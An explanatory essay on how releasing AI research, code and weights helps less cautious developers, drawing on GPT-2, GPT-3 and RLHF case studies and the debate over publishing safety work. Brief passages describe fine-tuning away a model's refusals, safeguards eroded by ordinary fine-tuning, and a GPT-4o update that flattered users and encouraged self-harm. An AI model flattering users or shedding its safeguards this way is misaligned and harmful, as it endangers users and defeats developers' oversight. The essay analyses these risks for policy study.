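# How releasing AI research benefits less cautious developers

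## What a release passes on and who gains most from it

Laboratories that develop artificial intelligence (AI) release much of their work to outsiders by publishing papers, posting code and datasets, offering trained models for download and selling access to models that run on the laboratories' own computers. Most people who use a release do nothing harmful with it. But a laboratory cannot limit a published paper to careful readers, so developers who skip the laboratory's precautions can learn from it too.

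Suppose a careful laboratory finds a better way to train models. Before offering its own model to customers, it carries out a safety evaluation, which tests what harm the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the trained refusals, input and output filters, and account monitoring that stop a model from helping with harm. The laboratory then publishes the method. Another company reads the paper, trains a model the same way and sells it without running any tests. That company is a less cautious developer, a term for any person or organisation that builds or adapts AI models without testing for dangerous behaviour or without keeping safeguards in place. How much did the paper help it?

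Such help is usually called uplift, meaning how much sooner, more cheaply or better an actor can do something because of a release. The amount of uplift depends on what the laboratory released and who uses it.

### From an idea to a finished model

Some of the best estimates of what each form of release saves other developers come from studying GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 set of case studies from Rethink Priorities, traces how other developers came to have similar models. Many of the estimates are rough, some spanning a factor of ten, and all concern one kind of model.

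The least a laboratory can release is the knowledge that something works. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a GPT-3, but according to Rethink Priorities, they lacked the insight that such a model would be so useful and that performance would rise so predictably with size. DeepMind had a better model seven months after GPT-3's publication. Rethink Priorities guesses that if OpenAI had kept its findings to itself, another six months would have passed before anyone else made the discovery, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

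A detailed paper also explains how the model was made, including its design, the training procedure and the many settings that a developer would otherwise have to find by trial and error. Knowing all the settings saves about 8% of the computing cost of copying a model like GPT-3. EleutherAI, an independent research collective that wanted to replicate GPT-3, took its settings from OpenAI's paper, which shortened its project by perhaps a month.

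Released code saves the recipient from writing and debugging a training program. No open code for training at this scale existed at the time, which delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta, which had more staff and experience, by about two weeks. Released data saves the recipient from collecting and cleaning text, and the lack of it delayed EleutherAI by roughly four weeks.

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without having to train one. Rethink Priorities puts the total computing cost of GPT-3, including failed attempts, at about $49 million, and that of Meta's copy two years later at $6 million. Running a downloadable model of the same size for a day cost about $240. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, to add abilities or remove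 refusals.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its maker cannot take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. After outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

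The last kind of release gives customers access only to a model's outputs. They send requests and the laboratory's computers return answers, but the laboratory keeps the weights. A GPT-3 customer paid about $4,000 for 150 million words of text, many times the cost of running a downloaded model. But the customer needed almost no skill, whereas a very good computer science graduate would have needed about three months to set up the downloaded model. The laboratory can watch for abuse and close accounts, but a developer can still collect the answers and train its own model on them. This is called distillation, and the model that produces the answers is called the teacher and the one trained on them the student.

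### What decides whether a release helps

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) presents a framework for the narrower question of whether publishing research that people could misuse increases or reduces misuse. A paper can help both the people planning an attack and the people trying to prevent it, so the answer depends on which group it helps more.

Shevlane and Dafoe begin with counterfactual possession, meaning that an attacker would have obtained the same knowledge without the release, either by discovering it alone or by getting it from other attackers. People disagree about whether to count the chance that another laboratory would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe say one has to look at everyone who might do harm, and most of them have far less talent and computing power than a state. This is their answer to the common argument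 that publication changes nothing because hostile states could do the research themselves. Many actors can rebuild a model from a paper, but very few outside the research community could have had the original insight.

Absorption capacity is the skill, money and computing power that an actor needs to put released research to use. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), points out that the originator of a freely published idea may enjoy a temporary monopoly because others need time to implement it, and that firms do original research partly to stay able to absorb other people's. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, divides an actor's capacity into technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang had malicious actors in mind, but the list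 applies to any recipient.

The sufficiency and transferability of a release also matter. Sufficiency is how much of what a user needs is in the release. A working tool may provide everything, while a theoretical result may need years of further investment. Transferability is how easily knowledge made for defence can be used for attack, or the reverse. The design of a system that detects machine-written text also helps people evade detection, but the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better nuclear bunker.

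How much defenders gain also depends on whether a good defence exists and whether they can put it into use without too much expense or disruption. They usually can for flaws in ordinary software, because programmers often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a case in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which is useful and which nobody can replace with an update. The defenders in AI are also often large technology companies, whose own researchers might well have reached the published insight anyway, so publication adds less for them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They don't consider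 the scientific and economic benefits of publication, so even a clear loss of security would not settle whether to publish.

### Why developers of middling ability gain most

Counterfactual possession and absorption capacity together imply that a release most helps developers in the middle range of ability, who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". The most able developers gain little because they would soon have found the same thing, and the least able gain little because they cannot use it.

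They draw it as a curve and put no numbers on it. A simple formula, which is an interpretation of their framework and not part of it, makes the result easier to see:

*months gained = months to find it unaided − months to absorb the release*

For an actor who cannot absorb the release, the gain is zero. The figures below are invented.

| Developer | Months to find it unaided | Months to absorb the paper | Months gained |
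|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rival | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Mid-sized developer | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Small group | would not find it | cannot absorb it | 0 |

The mid-sized developer takes six times as long as the strong rival to put the paper to use but gains eight times as much from it. If the laboratory also published its code, the mid-sized developer might need three months instead of six and would gain 27 months. If it released the weights, even the small group might be able to use the result.

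Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about the parts of a publication. A strong insight matters most to able researchers who could not quite have reached it themselves. Code matters more to weaker developers, since experts can reconstruct it from the paper, and weights matter most to those who cannot afford the training. The zone has no upper limit when only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, because even very strong laboratories then gain from reading about it. It has no lower limit when the release is a ready-made tool that people with hardly any skill can run and benefit from.

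GPT-3's history fits this reasonably well. Not having the code delayed EleutherAI about four times as long as it delayed Meta. Even strong developers like DeepMind and Google gained from the idea, because neither already had it. The cost of computing kept the weakest developers out. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group had publicly built a comparable model on its own in the two years after GPT-3 appeared. Once Meta and others made weights available in 2022, hundreds to thousands of people could run one.

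Across a whole field, gains of this kind shorten the lag, which is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in other developers' models. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to 12 months. Neither the lag nor the formula measures harm, since a developer could gain 24 months on a better spell-checker without giving anyone reason to worry.

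### Malicious and careless users

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework mostly concerns attackers, people who intend harm, but a less cautious developer may not intend any. In an appendix, they extend their analysis to people who use a technology negligently or who rank its risks below other goals. They mention biology laboratories with poor safety standards and the graduate student who released the Morris worm, a program he meant to be harmless but that proved much more virulent than he expected.

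Most of the analysis of deliberate misuse also applies to accidents caused by less cautious developers. One still has to ask whether these developers would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. The remedy differs because in an attack the technology is doing what the attacker wants, so defenders have to protect the target. An accident points to a defect in the technology, which researchers can repair either after publishing the work or while holding it back.

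A malicious actor removes an AI model's safeguards on purpose, while a careless developer can lose them without noticing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that even fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a model's refusals. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) observe in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that a laboratory can release a repaired version of an open model but cannot make anyone install it, and that a malicious user has every reason not to. A careless developer might well install it if they hear about it and the change takes little effort.

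Nobody can say with much confidence how common carelessness is. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical documentation of ten heavily downloaded open-weight model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model, gpt-oss, could do after someone had tampered with it. None of the ten organisations mentioned training meant to make safeguards harder to remove. Developers may run tests without reporting them, so the count is better evidence of what they disclose than of how careful they are.

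### The stakes on either side

A less cautious developer's gain is a concern partly because its untested models can give dangerous help that a test would have caught. The damage can also spread beyond that developer. Tse and colleagues note that a single altered copy of a model can reach a large number of users, and that products built on a popular base model inherit its flaws. The gain also puts pressure on careful rivals, because a laboratory can more easily spend months on testing when its nearest competitor is two years behind than when that competitor is two months behind. Bostrom feared that openness about code and scientific results could tighten competition around the arrival of advanced AI until no developer could win while using a safety method that took extra time or reduced performance.

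Open release also has benefits. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims against the model itself, and some work on how models function internally requires the weights. Defenders can run an open model on their own machines to look for weaknesses in their systems, without depending on a few suppliers. Hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their premises, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model to their needs. Seger and colleagues expect some future models to be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, but they agree that open release has so far brought substantial net benefits in most software and AI development. The International AI Safety Report (2026) says that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk where a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate.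 For more capable models, the argument is usually about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing tools already make possible. Assessing it requires agreement on what people could do without the release, and Zhang notes that this baseline is often difficult to establish.

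## GPT-2: a method published and a model held back

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on 14 February 2019, it had to judge what outsiders could already do without its help. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion numerical weights, called parameters. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in the text of eight million web pages, and it could continue almost any opening a user gave it. About half its attempts were reasonable on subjects that came up often in the training text, such as Brexit. It could do poorly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

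OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists misleading news articles, impersonation, and the automatic production of abusive posts, spam and phishing messages among the uses the company feared. People could already do all of this by hand, but a model would make it much cheaper to do in bulk.

OpenAI published a paper on the method, a model less than a tenth of the full size, and the code to run it. It kept back the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work anyway, but hoped that fewer organisations would be able to at first, and that everyone else would gain time to discuss the consequences.

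### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI released progressively larger versions over the rest of the year, a practice it called staged release. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported the last stage on 5 November.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI released with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The paper and code for generating text |
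| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a small part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | The associated code |

OpenAI based its May decision on an estimate of marginal risk. It thought the 355-million-parameter version was easier to misuse than the small one but much harder to misuse than the full model, and it believed many others could already train a similar model. It also considered how much human editing the output needed, how many people wanted the model for good purposes, and whether anyone seemed to be misusing the version already released.

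Meanwhile, OpenAI gave selected partners the larger models to study. By August, Cornell University was testing how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was examining how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon was looking for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was measuring how well detectors worked on fine-tuned versions of the model.

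The early results made OpenAI more cautious. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen some of the GPT-2 articles from the model's output, as a disinformation campaign might, so the 72% partly reflects human selection.

Detection was also harder than it looked. OpenAI thought a detector in everyday use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The accuracy of existing methods was in the low to mid 90s, and fine-tuning the model lowered it. To see why this gap matters, suppose a website receives a million posts a day and a program wrote 10,000 of them. A detector that is 95% accurate on both kinds of post catches 9,500 of the program's posts but also flags 49,500 that people wrote. At 99.9%, it catches 9,990 and wrongly flags 990.

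*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as a way to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Because outside researchers might fear losing their early access if they publish unflattering results, it proposes that a neutral board choose who gets access. Nobody has settled how long the stages should last. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

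### Grover and OpenGPT-2

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a similar model more than five times as large. But nobody had yet released a full-size version. The language software company Hugging Face had decided not to, and AI21 Labs had released only a model no bigger than those already available. By then, the public lacked access to the full model mainly because the groups that could build one chose not to share it.

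Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI took a more open approach with Grover, a model they designed to write fake news. They thought the best way to prepare for a malicious actor was to imitate one. They published the code with the research, gave the larger weights to researchers who asked by email, and made those weights public several months later. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, who interviewed Rowan Zellers, one of Grover's creators, the team reasoned that malicious actors would easily build their own model anyway, that defenders need to understand an attack to prepare for it, and that secrecy is poor protection.

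Grover's code soon helped two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, copy GPT-2. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, explains that the team altered Grover's code to match GPT-2's training objective and kept most of its settings. For data, they followed OpenAI's description and collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. OpenAI's paper included little about how the text had been cleaned, so they devised their own filters. They tried several times to get more details from OpenAI, without success.

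Training cost about $50,000 at cloud-computing prices, and Google donated computing time. The students released their weights between OpenAI's August and November releases, six to nine months after the original announcement. They compared the two models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and got similar scores on most datasets. They did not test whether readers found their model's writing as convincing as GPT-2's.

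Their work also produced a public substitute for the dataset OpenAI had withheld. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading the substitute almost 500,000 times a month.

AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, treats the copy as proof that a malicious actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. That seems right, although besides the paper, the students used Google's computers, Grover's code and a text-encoding tool that OpenAI had released with its small models. A spammer would probably have had to pay for the computing, but $50,000 is not much for a company or a state. OpenAI's paper passed on most of GPT-2's capability to anyone with some programming skill who could afford the training, so holding back the weights mainly stopped people who lacked the skill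 or the money.

### The argument from computer security

OpenAI called its policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means that a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker first and publishes the flaw once the maker has had time to repair it. One of OpenAI's critics, Gokaslan, pointed out to Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month, while OpenAI waited several. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected to the delay by arguing that these models were not dangerous. When his own team published a language model in full later that year, he said such models did carry dangers, and that researchers needed open access to guard against them.

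Gokaslan and colleagues claimed more specifically that large language models are the best tools for countering text written by large language models. OpenAI found some evidence for this in November, when detectors became more accurate and robust after it trained them on text from larger models. But defenders can train detectors this way with the text alone, and OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples for each model and setting in May, when the full weights were still private. Defenders need the weights to study how fine-tuning affects detection, and the Texas researchers had access to them as partners.

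Shevlane and Dafoe reply that, as with the faked voice on the telephone, nobody can patch the public's habit of trusting well-written prose. Some researchers suggested warning the public that more of what it read would be fake. But checking everything is a burden, and people who learn to be suspicious may also stop believing true reports.

They offer a better comparison from 2003, when a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He acknowledged that the only simple and complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, which buildings use because it is convenient. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. He had followed computer security's custom of publishing flaws, but locks are slow and expensive to replace.

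Detectors are the closest equivalent to a patch for machine-written text, but an attacker can use them too. Grover's creators ran its articles through their detector and discarded the ones it caught. The remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the researchers trained the detector on many such articles. A freely available detector could therefore help a propagandist choose which articles to post.

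The critics' other argument was that someone else would soon build the model anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this out of the decision and ask what they would want the whole field to do. GPT-2's history partly supports both views. Several groups that could have released a full-size model held back, so a shared norm was at least possible, but one group that disagreed was enough to make such a model public. A laboratory deciding by itself can hardly ignore that, because its restraint delays release only until another capable group publishes.

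### Whether anyone misused GPT-2

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no sign of them writing code or instructions for such attacks or carrying them out. It also said that it could not know of every threat and that determined actors could build their own models.

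This is weak evidence that the fear was mistaken. OpenAI made the statement on the day it released the largest model, so it had mostly observed the smaller ones. Machine-written text that fools its readers is also hard to count, especially with the unreliable detectors of 2019.

Even if there was no misuse, people could still disagree about why. GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth a spammer's time, which would make the delay unnecessary, or the delay may have kept a useful tool out of spammers' hands. The Brown students' copy counts a little against the second explanation, since it made a full-size model public before November and OpenAI still reported no clear misuse. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as models wrote more reliably and coherently, so a lack of misuse in 2019 is weak evidence about the models that followed.

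### Why copying GPT-3 took longer

With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI again published a detailed paper and withheld the weights, but it sold access to the model's outputs instead of releasing larger versions in stages. Ben Cottier, who wrote the Rethink Priorities case studies, found that the first deliberate copy, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months later, in May 2022. It scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, and researchers had to apply for its weights. By July 2022, anyone could download BLOOM, a model of similar size from BigScience, an international research collaboration. EleutherAI also tried to copy GPT-3 but reached only 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

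The main obstacle was the cost of computing. Meta's final training run cost about $1.7 million, some 34 times the price of the Brown students' copy of GPT-2. It would have cost more two years earlier. Cottier estimates that OpenAI's own final run cost $12 million, and better chips account for much of the fall. In a typical project of this kind, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries.

The second obstacle was finding people who knew how to train such large models, although money could partly make up for a lack of skill. Cottier estimates that with a computing budget of $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories had the staff and equipment to copy GPT-3. With $10 million, a developer could afford more failed attempts and would need only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them.

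Data was cheap by comparison, and most of the necessary ideas were in published papers. The developers of all nine models that Cottier studied published their model's design, training process and settings. They released code, data and weights much less often, and Cottier thinks those releases did less to spread the technology than the ideas and technical details did. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped developers up most, followed by donated computing time and then free software for training large models.

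Cottier calls the cumulative effect of smaller releases a "diffusion cascade". Even if a laboratory never releases a model, other people's datasets, tools and smaller models gradually provide what someone needs to copy it. Grover's code had helped the Brown students this way. NVIDIA first wrote its training software for its enlarged version of GPT-2, and that software later became part of the code behind both OPT-175B and BLOOM.

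Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and that DeepMind held back the paper on its large language model, Gopher, for nine. He believes both delays significantly slowed the spread of similar models, though he did not estimate by how much. With GPT-2, OpenAI had instead published the paper at once and delayed the weights. If Cottier is right about the importance of ideas, delaying the weights did little to slow the developers most able to build on the work.

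Withholding weights can also provoke others to release their own. Meta and BigScience presented their models as a response to restrictions that kept outside researchers from studying large language models. The Brown students had likewise released their model because OpenAI had not released the original. Cottier expected this push for openness to continue for at least five years, even as the leading laboratories published less. He cautions that many of his broader conclusions are based more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

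High computing costs also protect an unreleased model less as time passes. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) described how anyone could rent a server with eight graphics chips and train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch for $20. Cottier had expected that if computing became less of a barrier while laboratories kept their weights private, the laboratories' security and their decisions about which ideas to publish would matter more.

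## Training from human feedback: a safety method every developer adopted

OpenAI built GPT-2 and GPT-3 to be more capable than earlier models, so its papers predictably helped others build capable models. Research meant to make AI safer can have the same effect. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to behave in ways that people prefer. Researchers who worried about controlling advanced AI did much of the early work on it. Chatbot makers now commonly use some version of it, including those that do little other safety work.

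### How the method works

A model trained only to predict text often fails to do what its user wants. When someone asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it replied with more requests for stories. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better.

RLHF starts with those judgements. People look at two outputs and choose the one they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each output a score, and the gap between two scores determines the prediction:

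*probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))*

If the reward model gives output A a score of 2 and output B a score of 1, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is 73%. If people keep choosing B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. The gap between two chess players' ratings similarly gives each player's chance of winning. After training on enough comparisons, the reward model can score outputs that no person has seen.

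Finally, the main model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so the main model may produce outputs that score well but that people would dislike. To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the main model moves away from its starting point.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that training from human feedback could work with a practical amount of human effort. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, was concerned that an AI system might satisfy a simple hand-written goal without doing what people wanted. In most of the experiments, contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the better clip in each pair.

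With 700 comparisons per task, the system did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as one trained on the true score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The system beat ordinary reinforcement learning at a driving game, apparently because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, but it never got past the first level of another game. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which had no ready-made score, with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

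The reward model needs fresh feedback during training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons for the game Pong at the start, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies were very long.

Training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so anyone with the skill to follow the paper could afford to try it.

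### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

OpenAI then spent several years adapting the method to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company used it, with help from about 40 contractors, to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

| Training step | What taught the model | Prompts used |
|---|---|---|
| Copying examples | Answers written by contractors | 13,000 |
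| Training the reward model | Contractors' rankings of four to nine answers per prompt | 33,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores from the reward model | 31,000 |

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The final training of the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. A developer who couldn't afford to train a GPT-3 could therefore make a much smaller model that was more useful to ordinary customers than GPT-3. The contractors judged how well answers met customers' requests, not how much the models knew, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse on a test of truthfulness than a GPT-3 of its own size.

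The method also made the larger models safer in some ways. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request, it was about as toxic as GPT-3, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic.

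InstructGPT usually obeyed harmful requests because OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm during training. Ouyang and colleagues noted that models that follow instructions better are easier to misuse. They also noted that the same technique could teach a model to refuse, which they planned to explore later. RLHF therefore makes a model cautious only if the people comparing its answers reward caution.

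ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, brought the method to the public. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January. By then, other developers could read how to train the reward model, how many examples OpenAI had used and which settings had worked. A developer could also use preference training to make a model more helpful without using it to make the model safer. Hugging Face did this with Zephyr, a small chat model from October 2023. It used a simplified version of the training, with another AI model's rankings in place of people's, and warned that it had not trained Zephyr for safety in this way. Developers later used reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning too, by rewarding correct answers.

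### Did the research do more harm than good?

Other safety researchers criticised Paul Christiano, who led much of this work at OpenAI until early 2021, for making AI more profitable and so bringing dangerous systems closer. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, replied that the work had been worth doing. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to prove them wrong because more ambitious safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, need the same ingredients. He also thought researchers would learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by arguing about it.

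Christiano argued that RLHF had done little harm. In his view, training models to copy good example answers worked nearly as well, so RLHF had added little commercial value by then, and others would have adopted it anyway as models improved. He also argued that safety researchers were a small part of the field, so the side effects of their work should account for a small part of AI progress. He thought that if they had kept RLHF out of use, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then had to adjust more suddenly. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

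Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He thought RLHF was almost the only thing separating ChatGPT from GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He said no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up the method itself, except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. Christiano answered that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have done this or something equally good.

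Their estimates were closer than they first appeared. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that as plausible and guessed that without ChatGPT's release, advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka still expected the extra money to matter three to five times as much as typical AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards human-level AI.

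Christiano and Habryka disagreed most about whether training models to imitate good answers would have been an adequate substitute for RLHF. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 to imitate highly rated answers and the next with a reward model, and Christiano said that side-by-side comparisons showed a real but modest improvement. The two versions may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically in early 2023 that he called it commercially unviable. He attributed this to training without RLHF, but he relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. In OpenAI's own InstructGPT tests, contractors preferred models trained on examples to the original GPT-3 and preferred models trained with RLHF to both, so imitation would have given developers some but not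 all of the benefit.

Another critic argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work could not have done much good either. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner, and that one has to weigh the good this does against the harm. This is the same issue as counterfactual possession. When a method arrives earlier, safety researchers have more time to study it and everyone else has more time to profit from it.

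Christiano and Habryka estimated the effect on the whole field, so their estimates are little help in working out which developers gained most. If Christiano was right about Schulman's team, OpenAI would soon have had the method even without the safety researchers. A mid-sized developer with no reinforcement learning specialists might have waited much longer for it, and so gained more from publication.

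### Calls to stop publishing

Some people concluded that safety researchers should publish much less. Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, urged them to share results only in private with people they trust. Her main concern was alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. She argued that far more people are trying to make AI powerful than to align it, and that almost anything that helps people align AI also helps people make it powerful. She judged results by whether they help alignment more than capabilities, and thought they almost never do.

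One person replying to Leake argued that secrecy would hurt the smaller field more. Suppose there are ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, all equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities full time, capabilities research would speed up by only 10%. If they stayed in safety but stopped publishing, and this halved their speed, safety research would slow by 50%.

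Leake's test is about relative progress, so one can extend the calculation by dividing safety progress by capability progress. The table is based on the pessimistic assumption that published safety work helps capabilities as much as if all its authors had switched to capabilities work.

| | Safety progress | Capability progress | Safety ÷ capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 1 | 1.1 | 0.91 |
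| Keep secret | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

On these numbers, secrecy would only be better if publishing safety work more than doubled the speed of capabilities research. But the 50% is a guess, and secrecy would do less harm if private networks worked well. The calculation also treats all research as average, but RLHF may have helped capabilities far more than a typical safety paper. The person who made the calculation accepted that such exceptions would weaken it. A sensible policy might therefore be to publish most safety research and look much harder at the few results that could make AI products more useful.

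Others replied to Leake that a bare idea is worth little, because the field produces more ideas than anyone can test and experienced researchers ignore most of them. Researchers lack evidence about which ideas work. This argument is reassuring about speculative forum posts but less so about RLHF, because the 2022 paper gave developers that evidence, along with the details they needed to copy the result.

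Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, is a weaker example. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examined how such research had contributed to "Hungry Hungry Hippos", a paper proposing a new model design. It judged that the design would probably not bring powerful AI much closer. Even so, it concluded that better understanding can improve capabilities, and that most good interpretability research should be shared in less risky ways than publication. One such way is to show a result to a few trusted researchers before deciding whether to publish it. However, a single small effect is weak evidence about interpretability as a whole.

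### Do only careful laboratories adopt safety research?

A different argument holds that safety research can backfire even if it never improves capabilities. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 forum essay, argues that without regulation, only careful laboratories will adopt new precautions, which will slow them down and let reckless laboratories take the lead. P(doom) means the probability of an AI catastrophe. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a useful test of the argument's four premises.

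According to the essay, laboratories with better AI will improve it faster because they will attract more investment and use their own models for research. Both effects seem plausible, but followers have advantages too. Meta, for example, copied GPT-3 at a much lower cost. Every published method makes it harder for a leader to extend its lead.

The essay says that perhaps its weakest premise is that higher safety standards slow a laboratory down. Testing takes computing power, a failed test can mean retraining, and a careful company may turn down profitable contracts. But RLHF used very little of the total computing power and produced a model that customers liked better. Ouyang and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for the performance a model loses when it is made to behave as intended, and argued that developers might not adopt a method that caused a large loss. After adjusting the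 training, they found only small losses on standard tests. The premise is more convincing for months of testing before a launch, which customers never see, though the essay allows that even then safer laboratories might win business customers or avoid expensive failures.

The premise that reckless laboratories are more dangerous than careful ones is true if their models are about equally capable. But a careful laboratory with a much more powerful model could still pose the greater risk, so the premise has to account for capabilities as well as attitudes.

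Developers of every kind adopted RLHF because it made their products better. Without strong policy work, however, careful laboratories seem more likely than reckless ones to adopt precautions that bring no commercial benefit. In Casper and colleagues' review, for example, only OpenAI reported tampering tests.

The argument is therefore stronger against expensive precautions than against safety research in general. Even against expensive precautions, it holds only if careful laboratories adopt enough of them to lose the lead, and if the harm from losing it outweighs the benefit of their safer models. Research that makes tests faster or cheaper would weaken the effect. To make every laboratory meet the same standard, the essay recommends more lobbying and policy work, ideally without cutting research.

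RLHF's success has a drawback, though. Careless developers most readily adopt safety methods that also improve their products, and these methods are the most likely to make them more competitive.

Careless developers' customers can still benefit. A company that copies InstructGPT's training only to please customers may also get a model that invents fewer facts and responds better to requests for respectful language. If it also copies training for refusals, its model may refuse some dangerous requests even if nobody at the company has thought much about them. This helps most against accidents and casual misuse. A malicious developer can leave out the refusal training, keep the improved obedience and end up with a more useful and more dangerous model than before.

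### Safety research that laboratories keep private

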